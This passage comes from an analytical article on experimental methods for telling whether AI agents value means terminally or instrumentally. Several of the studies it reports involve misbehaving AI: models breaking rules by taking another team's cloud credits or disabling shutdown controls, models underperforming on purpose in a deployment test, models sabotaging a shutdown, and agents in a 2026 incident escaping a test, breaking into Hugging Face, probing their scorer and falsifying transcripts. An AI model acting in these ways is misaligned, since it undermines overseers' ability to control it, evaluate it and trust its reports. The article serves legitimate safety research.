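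After 100 failures this is still about 9.1, and after 1,000 it is 5. It doesn't fall to 2 until about 4,000 failures. An experimenter who stopped after a few hundred rounds would see the agent keep paying for useless tokens, even though it wanted only the prize.

Agent I persists this long mostly because it assumes that the rate never changes. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 1% chance in each round that the trade will close for good. After 1,000 successes, an ordinary failure is so unlikely that a single failure makes the agent about 91% sure that the trade has closed. It then expects less than 1 from a token, so it stops. If it thinks the chance of closure is one in 10,000 per round, it stops after two failures. Agents with the same values and the same experience can therefore persist for one round or for thousands, so how long an agent persists is, on its own, weak evidence of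 what it values.

A cached value fades with each failure, as in extinction. If it starts at 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, it falls to 2.06 after 15 failures and 1.85 after 16, so the agent then stops giving up 2 units of reward for it.

The experimenter can test the belief separately with a side bet. The agent can pay 2 for a ticket that brings the same prize if a trade would succeed, with no token involved. An agent that pays 2 for a token because it expects the trade to work should buy the ticket too. If it refuses the ticket but still buys the token, a false belief about the trade can't explain its choice. This test works only if the agent understands such bets.

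Beliefs can also explain simpler mistakes. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to read, from the language model's internal activations, where it believed that it, its goal and the walls were. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the classifiers recovered. The classifiers were only about 70% to 75% accurate, so the figure is rough, but it shows that an observer could easily mistake a false belief for an odd preference.

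### When the agent can no longer learn

Developers usually stop training a network before they deploy it, which fixes its weights and any cached value stored in them. The agent that would have stopped after 16 failures if it had kept learning instead gives up 2 for useless tokens indefinitely, as agent T does. Long extinction can separate cached from terminal value in a rat, which keeps learning, but not in a frozen network.

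Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that an agent can take into account when choosing its policy from changes made afterwards. A thermostat can't adapt if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Similarly, most reinforcement learning policies would change only if they were retrained. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. If an experimenter closes the trade without giving any sign, a frozen policy can't respond, so its persistence is no evidence of terminal value.

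A frozen agent can still act on what it observes, so the experimenter should mark the closure with a sign the agent understands. Teaching the sign by closing the token trade during training would penalise any *w* above the price of a token, and might remove the trait in question. The experimenter can instead teach it with other goods, for example by including a shop in training that buys shells and shows a red light when it is closed. In the test, the red light appears over the token trade for the first time. The agent may fail to apply the sign to tokens, so the experimenter should first try it on something else that is new to the agent. Schulz and Scheuber require a similar check before anyone concludes that a description has no effect on a model.

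Language models have fixed weights too, but they can use information in their context, the text of the current conversation, so an experimenter can tell the model that tokens no longer buy anything. Schulz and Scheuber note that a new conversation clears the context, so the experimenter has to repeat the information in every run. Changing what the means can do is also better than describing the situation more dramatically. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested language models on office tasks, making a shortcut more useful had more effect than raising the stakes.

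Language models add a further difficulty, which Schulz and Scheuber call extrapolation from training text. In stories and games, a key lying on the floor usually turns out to be useful. A model may pick up a key because such texts tend to continue that way, even if nothing in its later training gave it a terminal value for keys. Using an invented object with an invented use would avoid most of these associations.

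The experimenter could also let a copy of the agent keep learning with the trade closed. In a rat, the similar procedure of extinction lowers the stored estimate of what a signal leads to and leaves the rat's basic likes alone. In a network trained on an external reward, by contrast, each useless token now brings a reward of −2, so training weakens any tendency to take one, whether it comes from a cached value or a terminal value. An agent that gives up tokens after retraining might therefore have had either. The comparison is cleaner if the agent's reward model is separate from its value function, because the experimenter can freeze the reward model and let the value function relearn.

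### What choices alone cannot rule out

Amin and Singh's procedure for recovering an agent's rewards assumes that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat a policy as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into actions. They prove that any reward function fits any policy if we pair it with a suitable planner. In particular, three trivial pairs always fit:

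- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does in each situation, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward;
- the same rewards with a minus sign, with a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward.

The first pair describes agent H. The second pair is an extreme form of terminal value, and it fits agent I as well. We can say that agent I enjoys picking up tokens while the trade is open and enjoys leaving them when the trade is closed. No further choice could refute this description, because we could extend it to include whatever the agent chose.

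Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and argue that the trivial pairs are among the simplest that fit. They also argue that any sensible pair has a similarly simple counterpart with the opposite rewards. An observer therefore needs some assumption about the agent that doesn't come from its behaviour.

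The result is about human preferences but applies to any agent. The token tests rely on *w* being the same whether or not the trade is open. That assumption is reasonable if *w* is a liking for tokens as such, and an experimenter should state it. Evidence about the planner can also help. If an agent solves unrelated problems that take several steps of foresight, it is less plausible that the agent only ever takes immediate reward.

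Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, find limits on predicting even agents that plan perfectly. They assume that an agent maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the result of each decision in training. They then work out when an observer can rule out a decision in a changed environment. One theorem covers changes that fix a variable at a given value, such as closing the trade.

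We can apply this theorem to agent I by rescaling its payoffs to run from 0 to 1. Unless the trade was closed in more than five-sixths of training rounds, we can't then prove from the agent's training behaviour that it will leave the token when someone closes the trade. The requirement is so strict because the theorem allows for hidden differences between rounds in which the trade happened to be closed and a round in which an experimenter closes it. Closing the trade at random during training removes this worry. Bellot and colleagues also prove that experience of several deliberately changed environments can make an agent more predictable.

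They also show that if an agent knows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The experimenter should therefore make the change specific. They show the same is true if the agent maximises some utility of its own, unless the observer assumes some relation between that utility and the recorded reward. An unknown *w* is a case of this.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) objects more generally that tests for goals measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Its example is a mouse that runs to some cheese, which might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Agent T might likewise value tokens, yellow objects or the act of picking things up. Replacing the token with a blue one or a grey disc can narrow this down, though never completely. But we can still test the prediction that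 an agent will give up as much as 3 for a token it can't use, whatever we call the state behind that behaviour.

### Choosing an environment that magnifies the difference

When the trade is closed, agent T takes one token per round and loses 2. In a different environment, the same *w* could ruin its performance. Marklund and colleagues show how to build such an environment, although they study a different problem, reward functions that a machine learns from human choices. People often prefer a course of events because it ends in a promising state. Common learning methods treat this as a preference for the state itself, so the learned reward function rewards means as if they were ends.

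Their example is the cycle from the first section, in which an agent waits, passes through the means at a reward of −1, reaches the end and returns to waiting. Let *M* be the reward at the end and ε the chance that an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds. An agent that always moves on then earns

ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

per step. With the earlier values of ε = 0.01 and *M* = 20, this is about 0.19.

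Now suppose the agent also gains *w* for each step at the means. Marklund and colleagues' conditions imply that it will do best by staying there for good if

*w* − 1 > ε*M*/(1 + ε).

With the same numbers, an agent with a *w* above about 1.2 never leaves and earns −1 per step by the original reward. An agent with a *w* of 1.1 moves on and earns 0.19. Observers would easily notice the difference.

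The example makes a terminal value more visible, but it can still miss smaller ones, since *w* has to exceed the loss from staying. The experimenter can detect smaller values by reducing that loss and making the end harder to reach. If the loss is 0.1 for each step at the means and ε is 0.001, a *w* of about 0.12 is enough.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem concerns a reward function that mixes the true reward with the value function, which also counts future rewards. Let β be the value function's share of the mixture. They prove that for any β above zero, the agent earns −1 per step if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. It is sufficient for ε to be below β/3 and *M* to be above 9/β². For a 10% mixture, that means an ε below 1/30 and an *M* above 900.

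In this theorem, a larger *M* makes staying more attractive, because the mistaken reward rises with the value of the means, which rises with the worth of the end. A fixed *w* doesn't grow with *M*, so a larger *M* gives the agent more reason to move on. An experimenter looking for a fixed *w* should therefore keep ε*M* small rather than simply offer a bigger prize.

The mathematics also applies to an agent with its own *w*, but the results on learning from human choices are no reason to expect training on a correct reward to produce one. The theorem also describes an optimal policy, while a trained network may get stuck at the means by mistake. A control environment should therefore include a similar stopping place without the means.

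The agent must also look far enough ahead. Marklund and colleagues assume that it maximises its average reward over unlimited time. If it instead discounts future rewards, with *w* = 2, ε = 0.01 and *M* = 20, its choice depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, staying at the means is worth 100 and moving on is worth about 41, so it stays. At 0.9, staying is worth 10 and moving on is worth about 20, so it takes the prize. A short-sighted agent could therefore pass this test with the same terminal value as a far-sighted agent that fails it.

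In the token task, agent T gains *w* only when it picks a token up, so the experimenter has to let it repeat the pickup. Suppose the agent loses nothing by putting the token down, loses 2 by picking it up again, and waits 100 steps for a new token after each trade. Putting the token down, picking it up and trading it each take one step. With a *w* of 3, trading yields agent T 11 every 102 steps, or about 0.11 per step. Picking the token up and putting it down yields 1 every two steps, or 0.5 per step. In the long run, agent T does best by never trading, while agent I trades every token.

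Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the end is rewarding but rarely available, and the means is unrewarding in itself but easy to return to. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check locks repeatedly. The therapist first asks a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so if the reward function gives credit for each short success, the therapist could get more reward by asking for one-minute successes indefinitely than by curing patients.

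### What four hypotheses predict

The final table compares planned instrumental value with habit, cached value and terminal value. Researchers have often treated habit and cached value as the same thing. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts attribute habit to repetition instead of cached value. The two need separate columns because an agent with a cached value of 10 refuses to pay 11, while an agent acting purely from habit ignores the price.

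The table assumes that the agent knows about each change, that the prize is worth 10, that the stored value is 10, that *w* is 3, and that the habit covers only tokens within reach. If the agent's weights are frozen, any behaviour the table describes with "until" or "at first" continues indefinitely.

Even in a frozen agent, the price tests can separate a cached value from agent T's terminal value. Agent T still cares about the prize, so the most it will pay for a token falls as the prize shrinks, while an agent with a cached value will pay as much as before. But an agent that cared only about tokens would also pay the same whatever the prize. In a frozen agent, no test in the table can distinguish that kind of terminal value from a cached one.

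| Change | Planned instrumental value | Habit | Cached value | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize worthless, token costs 2 | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it until the stored value falls below 2 | Takes it |
| Trade closed, token costs 2 | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it until the stored value falls below 2 | Takes it |
| Trade closed, token needs a new action | Does not act | Does not act | Acts until the stored value falls too low | Acts if *w* exceeds the total cost |
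| Price raised, full prize | Pays up to 10 | Pays any price | Pays up to 10 | Pays up to 13 |
| Price raised, half prize | Pays up to 5 | Pays any price | Pays up to 10 at first | Pays up to 8 |
| Extra token that cannot be spent | Pays nothing | Pays any price | Pays up to 10 at first | Pays up to 3 |
| Button gives the prize for 1, token costs 2 | Uses the button | Takes the token | Takes the token until it learns the button's value | Takes the token |

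## Run the test on trained agents: what has been found

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which an agent might learn to seek a means even where it leads to no reward. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it, and stepping on a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. Barnett suggested training the agent where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so that it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to its next key. An agent that only collected keys would then score well without looking for chests. After training, the experimenter would reverse the proportions and see whether the agent went after keys or chests.

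Barnett also suggested writing two agents by hand for comparison, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. Even an agent that wants only chests may pick up some useless keys by mistake or because they lie on its way, so the useful question is which hand-written agent the trained one resembles more.

### Agents that collect too many keys

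The *Keys and Chests* experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* followed most of this plan. The agents saw only pixels. They trained with two chests for every key, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, they routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The researchers describe the agents as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

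Collecting surplus keys meant giving up little reward, because a chest earns the same reward whenever the agent opens it, apart from the discount for delay. With a discount factor of 0.999, for example, a ten-step detour lowers the discounted reward from the last chest by only 1%. A terminal value of just over 1% of a chest would justify that detour, but a small mistake about how many chests were left could also produce it. The test could therefore detect a very weak terminal value, but it could also easily mistake an error for one.

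Some agents lost much more reward by pursuing pictures of keys they already had. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys an agent is carrying. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures and left the remaining chests unopened.

At least three explanations fit these results:

- The agent values keys, as agent T values tokens.
- It follows a visual rule, such as moving towards anything that looks like a key.
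- It wants chests but never learned when a key stops being useful. Every key in the training mazes had a chest to open, so the agent had no reason to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.

The agents' chase after the displayed keys favours the visual rule, because an agent that valued keys and understood the display would gain nothing by chasing them. But an agent that valued keys could also have mistaken the pictures for real keys, so the chase doesn't rule out a terminal value. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agents probably seldom carried several keys at once and had little chance to learn that the pictures in the corner were out of reach.

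Two more test mazes would help. In a maze with keys but no chests, an agent that wants chests would have no reason to collect anything, while the other two kinds of agent would still go for the keys. In a maze with a key drawn where the agent knows it can't reach, only an agent following the visual rule would head for the key. Both mazes would be unlike anything in training, and the agent might wander aimlessly in them, so the experimenter should also run mazes in which grey discs replace the keys.

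The published experiment lacks several other controls. In a related test, agents choosing between a yellow gem and a red line chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. For the keys, the main text gives only "routinely" and "occasionally" instead of a rate, and it makes no comparison with Barnett's two hand-written agents. The researchers tested their CoinRun agents more thoroughly. They varied how often the coin moved during training, and they used a wall that the agent could walk through to separate two possible goals, moving right and reaching the wall. They did neither for the keys. This is reasonable because they only meant to show that a plausible proxy goal exists, and they point out that other goals might explain the same behaviour. But the experiment doesn't settle whether the agents valued keys terminally.

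The paper also contains a formal method for comparing such explanations. It treats each possible goal *R* as a hypothesis about the agent and updates on the path τ that the agent takes:

η(*R* | τ) ∝ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*).

Here η(*R*) is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand, and *p*(τ | *R*) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take that path. The method also includes the hypothesis that the system is a "device", a policy that pursues no goal, much like agent H. In a small grid world, when an agent walked to where its goal used to be, the path was millions of times more likely for an agent with a goal than for a device. When a policy had memorised one route and got stuck after starting somewhere else, the method gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal.

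This would be a good way to deal with habit, but it can only compare goals the experimenter thinks of. In the grid world, every candidate goal was to reach a particular square. To apply the method to keys, the experimenter would have to include an agent that values only chests, agents that also value keys to various degrees, and agents that value only chests but misjudge how many they can open. The researchers acknowledge that choosing sensible starting probabilities for goals is hard, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical as environments get larger.

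Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built their own version of *Keys and Chests* and stated both goals explicitly. The true goal rewards only chests, and the proxy goal rewards keys as well. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish the two goals. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish them, because an agent pursuing the proxy makes long detours for keys and reaches the chests late.

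Their analysis suggests two further checks. The first is the order in which an agent visits keys and chests in ordinary training mazes. This order may already contain some evidence, because even where keys are scarce, an agent pursuing the proxy goal collects them somewhat earlier than is best for opening chests. The second is whether the agent collects surplus keys before opening the last chest it can, which ends the episode. An agent that values keys should do this even when it has an open route to that chest, whereas one that just goes to the nearest key or chest would often leave keys behind.

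### A language model and a useless key

An experimenter can tell a language model what a key is for. In their grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Arghal and colleagues explained in the prompt that keys open doors and let the model see the whole grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its goal in all 100 runs.

With the door removed, the model had all the information it needed to determine that the key was useless, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. 97.2% of its moves followed a shortest path, but 75% of the rest took it towards the key.

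Neither figure is easy to interpret without a comparison. On open floor, two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent nearer to any given square, so even random mistakes would often be steps towards the key. If we treat the runs as independent, the 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 26%. Even agent I takes a useless token costing 2 in 12% of rounds in the noisy version of the token task. To interpret the 17%, we also need to know how often the model would step on the same square if that square held a different letter with no meaning.

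Arghal and colleagues did include a control for their layout with two equally short paths, where the model picked up the useless key in 67.3% of runs. They also ran the model on matching grids without the key, and its routes there overlapped with the originals by an average of only 65.6%. They conclude that the key attracted the model. This is probably right, but the model chooses partly at random, so two runs on the same grid would also differ somewhat. It would be more direct to measure how often the model took the same path when there was no key on it. The model also reached its goal less often with the key present, in 71.4% of runs against 75.5%, but with about 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be chance.

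The researchers suggest that the model did not always suppress the association between keys and progress that it had learned in training. If so, its attraction to the key resembles a habit or a cached value more than a considered preference for keys. Replacing the key with an invented object that has the same stated use would test where the attraction comes from. If the model valued anything the prompt describes as useful, it should still make detours for the new object when there is nothing to use it on, whereas an attraction that came from the word "key" or from games should disappear.

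### Shortcuts that no longer help

*Instrumental Choices*, a set of office-like tasks by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, comes closer to a proper test of the payoff link. Ten models attempted each of the seven tasks three times under each of eight conditions, for 210 runs per condition. The shortcuts included taking another team's cloud credits and disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. The table shows five of the conditions, with some counts calculated from the percentage-point differences that the paper reports.

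| Condition | Runs in which a model took the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the stakes described as critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the informative comparison because the only planned difference between them was whether the shortcut helped to complete the task. In both conditions, the rules permitted the shortcut and the official route was open. When the shortcut didn't help, its use was 7.6 percentage points lower, almost zero. We would expect this if the models took credits or disabled controls only to complete the task.

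Permission matters here because a rule can hide a terminal value. A model that leaves another team's credits alone when the rules forbid taking them may want the credits but obey the rules. Once the rules allow it to take them, obedience no longer gives it a reason to hold back. A model that valued credits for themselves could then have taken some by running a few extra commands.

The small counts limit this conclusion. One case in 210 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%. Each model had only 21 runs in this condition, so even a model that never took the useless shortcut could have a true rate of 13%. The result therefore can't rule out this behavior in any particular model.

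The runs also weren't independent. Across the benchmark, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. The 17 cases in the useful condition may therefore come from a few combinations of model and task. If all three repetitions of a combination always turned out the same way, those 17 cases would amount to about six combinations, against at most one in the useless condition. Chance would split seven combinations at least that unevenly about one time in eight. The evidence is stronger than this, but weaker than the very strong result we would get by treating all the runs as independent.

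The third limit is that a model with no use for a shortcut may never look at it closely enough to consider taking it. The useless condition is therefore good evidence that these models don't go looking for credits or longer running times during other work, but weaker evidence about what they would do if someone offered them these things directly.

The records of the runs also suggest that the models were trying to complete their tasks. The researchers had three language models, including one of the ten they had tested, examine all 86 cases. In 83 of them, the audit supported the view that the model took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first, and in 78 it explicitly linked the shortcut to the task. An agent that wanted the credits themselves would have had less reason to try the official route first. The researchers caution that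 what a model says about how its action relates to the task doesn't establish its motive.

In a small follow-up, the researchers tested two Gemini models on three of the tasks with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then added a tool for reporting that the official route was blocked, and accepted such a report as completing the task. This option resembles the button that gives the prize without a token. With the tool available, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 18 runs, and the other 14 runs ended with an accepted report.

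Reminding the models to report problems instead of breaking the rules also reduced the number of shortcuts to 4 out of 18, though it gave them no accepted way to finish. The new tool may therefore have worked mainly as a reminder of the rules, which makes its result weaker evidence that most of the shortcuts served only to get the task accepted as complete. The four remaining shortcuts don't demonstrate a terminal value either, because a model may have wanted to fix the budget problem the user had described, which a report alone would not do.

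A much larger study found that incentives explain only part of such behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes more than 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 environments. The institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, varied 12 features of the situation independently. It classed six of them as strategic because they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. These included a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict between its goals and those of its operators. The other six included the date of the scenario and instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of.

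On average, strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in how often models broke the rules. Giving a model an explicit goal and implying that people in the scenario had different aims each raised the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5. The researchers acknowledge that the one-half figure depends on which features they chose. The study also wasn't designed to distinguish instrumental values from terminal ones. Both a model that values continued operation as a way to finish its work and one that values it for its own sake should respond to a threat of shutdown.

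A shortcut can also serve an end that the experimenter hasn't considered. *Model Incrimination* (2026) reports that one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took shortcuts because it tended to prefer actions that required less effort. For such a model, a shortcut that doesn't help complete the task may still be useful because it saves effort, so the experimenter should rule this out before calling a means useless.

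### Did the model think it had been asked to?

All these tests assume that the model understood what its user wanted. If the model thought the user was asking for the behaviour, the behaviour is evidence of obedience. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, 2026) shows how much this can matter.

In one environment, models underperformed on purpose. The model learned that a test would decide whether it could be deployed. It then read in a file that if it scored above 50% on some arithmetic questions, its developers would not deploy it and would remove some of its abilities. DeepSeek R1 could answer almost all the questions, but scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. This looks like a model protecting itself or seeking deployment.

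R1's written reasoning suggested something else. It often quoted a sentence in which the developers said they wanted to determine whether it could be deployed. Together with the rule about scores above 50%, R1 took this to mean that they wanted a low score. Kroiz and Singh tried two ways of removing the misunderstanding:

- In one version, they deleted the sentence, made the file longer, and marked the section on consequences as being for developers only. R1 then underperformed in 6.5% of runs.
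- In the other, they deleted the sentence, made the file longer, and moved the consequences to a list of past changes at the bottom, with a note that the policy still applied. R1's rate fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, and o3's from 31.6% to 0%.

R1 still scored that badly sometimes, but only about as often as when it had every reason to do well. A high score had the same consequences in both versions, so a model that wanted deployment strongly enough would have kept underperforming, whether it wanted deployment for its own sake or for what it could do afterwards. Kroiz and Singh conclude that confusion about the user's intent fully explained the behaviour.

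That conclusion is a little too strong, because each version changed several things at once. The researchers removed the misleading sentence, but they also put the consequences in a longer file, in a place that models had less reason to read or were supposed to ignore. R1 may have underperformed less because it no longer misread the request, or because it attended less to the consequences. The researchers could separate these explanations by deleting only the misleading sentence and leaving the consequences as prominent as before. The experiment does show that neither model valued deployment enough to act on information it had no instruction to use.

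Singh and Kroiz raise this problem in a companion study. They call changing the prompt or the environment by far their most effective way of checking a motive, but warn that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. One of their cases also shows why removing one motive at a time can be misleading. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and it discovered that the company's main client used the company's product to watch an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in 65% of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling details, the rate fell to 35%, and when they removed several other possible motives as well, it fell to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but lowered the rate once other motives were gone.

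A terminal value for a means could go undetected in the same way. While the means is useful, the agent already has enough reason to seek it, so a small extra liking doesn't change its behavior. An experimenter who removes only the liking, for example by swapping the token for an unfamiliar object with the same use, may see no change and wrongly conclude that the agent never liked the token.

Asking the model for its motives would not have solved the problem. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once, and removing the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading a model's reasoning to generate hypotheses, then testing them by changing the environment. Since nobody can look up the true motive, the paper relies on several independent experiments giving the same answer.

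### Resisting shutdown to finish the job

Kroiz and Singh cite a better-known case of unclear instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even after being told to allow it. Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

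Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who later advised Kroiz and Singh, rebuilt the environment and ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to ask for the next problem and so trigger the shutdown. Each version of the instructions had 1,000 runs:

| What the model knew | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No warning about shutdown in the initial instructions | 7% |
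| A shutdown message may appear, and it should allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and its developers will wipe it and install a newer model | 100% |

In the non-compliant runs with the first warning, the model's reasoning was about how to finish its maths task or save its progress. With the priority instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs as well.

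Another of their variations bears more directly on terminal value. They told the model to shut down only after it had submitted its answers, when staying on could no longer help with the task. A model that wanted to keep running only to finish its work would then have no reason to resist, unlike one that valued running for its own sake. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs.

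The models resisted in none of the 1,000 runs, which puts the true rate of resistance in this situation below about 0.3%. But they could stay on only by disobeying a direct instruction, and developers train models heavily to follow instructions. So the test could detect a desire to keep running only if it was stronger than the tendency to obey. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible. An experimenter could look for one by letting a model that has finished its work choose whether to keep running, with no instruction either way.

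They also found that the models may not have believed the shutdown was real. In a third of its non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 89% of its non-compliant runs with a warning, though there were fewer of these. If a model treats the shutdown as a puzzle, neither resistance nor compliance reveals much about whether it wants to survive.

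In its reply, Palisade agrees that the models resisted mainly to complete the task, and says it never claimed otherwise. On this account, continued operation had instrumental value for the models. But Palisade found that some of the models it tested still resisted when given the instruction to prioritise shutdown. It also objects that enough searching can turn up a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

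This objection is valid for the runs with the priority instruction. An explicit order can suppress an action whatever the motive behind it, so the models' 100% compliance in those runs is weak evidence of what they valued. The runs in which the models had already finished their tasks are better evidence, because the researchers made staying on no longer useful without strengthening the order.

### What the agents in the July incident were after

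Outside the laboratory, investigators usually have to work from records of what agents did. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

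The inference is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning. These records show that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had almost nothing to gain by stealing answers. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so they thought they needed to know how the scorer worked to get a passing score.

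This is close to a natural version of one of the tests in the token task. The agents already had as many answers as they could use, and they turned to something else they thought would help. On METR's account, information about the scorer was therefore a means to the end of a passing score.

The information was worth much less than the agents believed. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents feared, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew this but not what the agents believed might have concluded that they were pursuing the information for its own sake. A simpler explanation, based on their written reasoning, is that they were mistaken about what the information was for.

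Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do this. These agents might have valued the information itself or the other agents' success. Some also believed that they had already ruined their own chances by seeing an answer too early, and if so, they had little to lose. METR's records make this last explanation plausible for those agents, but nobody offered them a choice that would distinguish it from the other two.

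METR describes the limits of its evidence. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The records lacked a small part of the relevant activity. The agents under study had also been looking for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

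The most important limit is that the investigators could not repeat the episode with the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. With a working copy, they could have told some agents that the scorer checked only the answer, and told the others nothing. If the agents in the first group believed the investigators, those that wanted the information only to pass should submit their answers and stop investigating the scorer.

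## Look inside the agent for how the value is computed

An investigator with a working copy of an agent can examine its internal computation as well as rerun it in new situations. A neural network turns what it observes into an action through a long series of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, and the investigator can read and change any of them. Doing so could show directly whether the agent computes the value of a means from the value of the end.

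In the token task, an agent that plans puts the worth of picking up a token at

*p* × (worth of the prize) − 2 + *w*,

where *p* is the chance that the trade works, 2 is the cost and *w* is zero for agent I. Suppose the trade always works, and we could reach into the agent and cut the worth of the prize from 10 to 0. The total would fall from 8 to −2 in agent I, and from 11 to 1 in an agent T with a *w* of 3. An agent with a cached value has simply stored the number 8, so its value would stay at 8.

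The size of the fall measures the instrumental part of the value. Whatever remains after we add back the cost is either cached or terminal. A fall alone doesn't rule out a terminal value, because agent T's total falls by as much as agent I's.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) give a reason to look for this kind of dependence. They argue that goals combine flexibly with knowledge about the world. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. They call this perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, and note that devaluation experiments use it. Internal evidence would have to show the agent combining its goals with its knowledge in this way.

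### Planning, caching and a case in between

A computation is *model-based* if the agent stores how actions change the world and what each outcome is worth, and combines the two when it chooses. It is *model-free* if the agent stores only how well each action has paid off in each situation. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes model-based computation as a "tree" and model-free computation as a "cache". Using the cache takes less computation, but the cache doesn't store which state an action leads to, so it contains no link between a token and a prize.

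*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain runs both systems and lets whichever has the less uncertain predictions control behaviour. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* explains that this would account for the habits rats form with long practice, because the model-based system dominates early in training and the cache takes over once its predictions become reliable.

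A cache adjusts slowly because a change has to travel back through the chain of actions. Suppose an agent has cached a value of 8 for picking up a token and 10 for trading it, and after each action it moves the stored value halfway towards what it just experienced. The prize then becomes worthless. The first round lowers the value of trading to 5 but leaves the value of picking up at 8, because the pickup led to a situation the agent still valued at 10. Over the next three rounds the value of picking up falls to 5.5, 3 and 1.1, and in the fifth round it drops below zero. A model-based agent that knew about the prize would not have picked up any tokens.

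Between these two lies the *successor representation*, which Dayan introduced. For each situation, the agent stores how much time it expects to spend in every later situation, counting distant visits for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets out the mathematics. In a simplified form, the value of a situation *s* is

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) *R*(*s′*),

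where *M*(*s*, *s′*) is the expected discounted number of visits to *s′* after starting in *s*, *R*(*s′*) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all situations *s′*. An agent that has stored *M* can recompute every value as soon as a reward changes, as *Reward Bases* points out.

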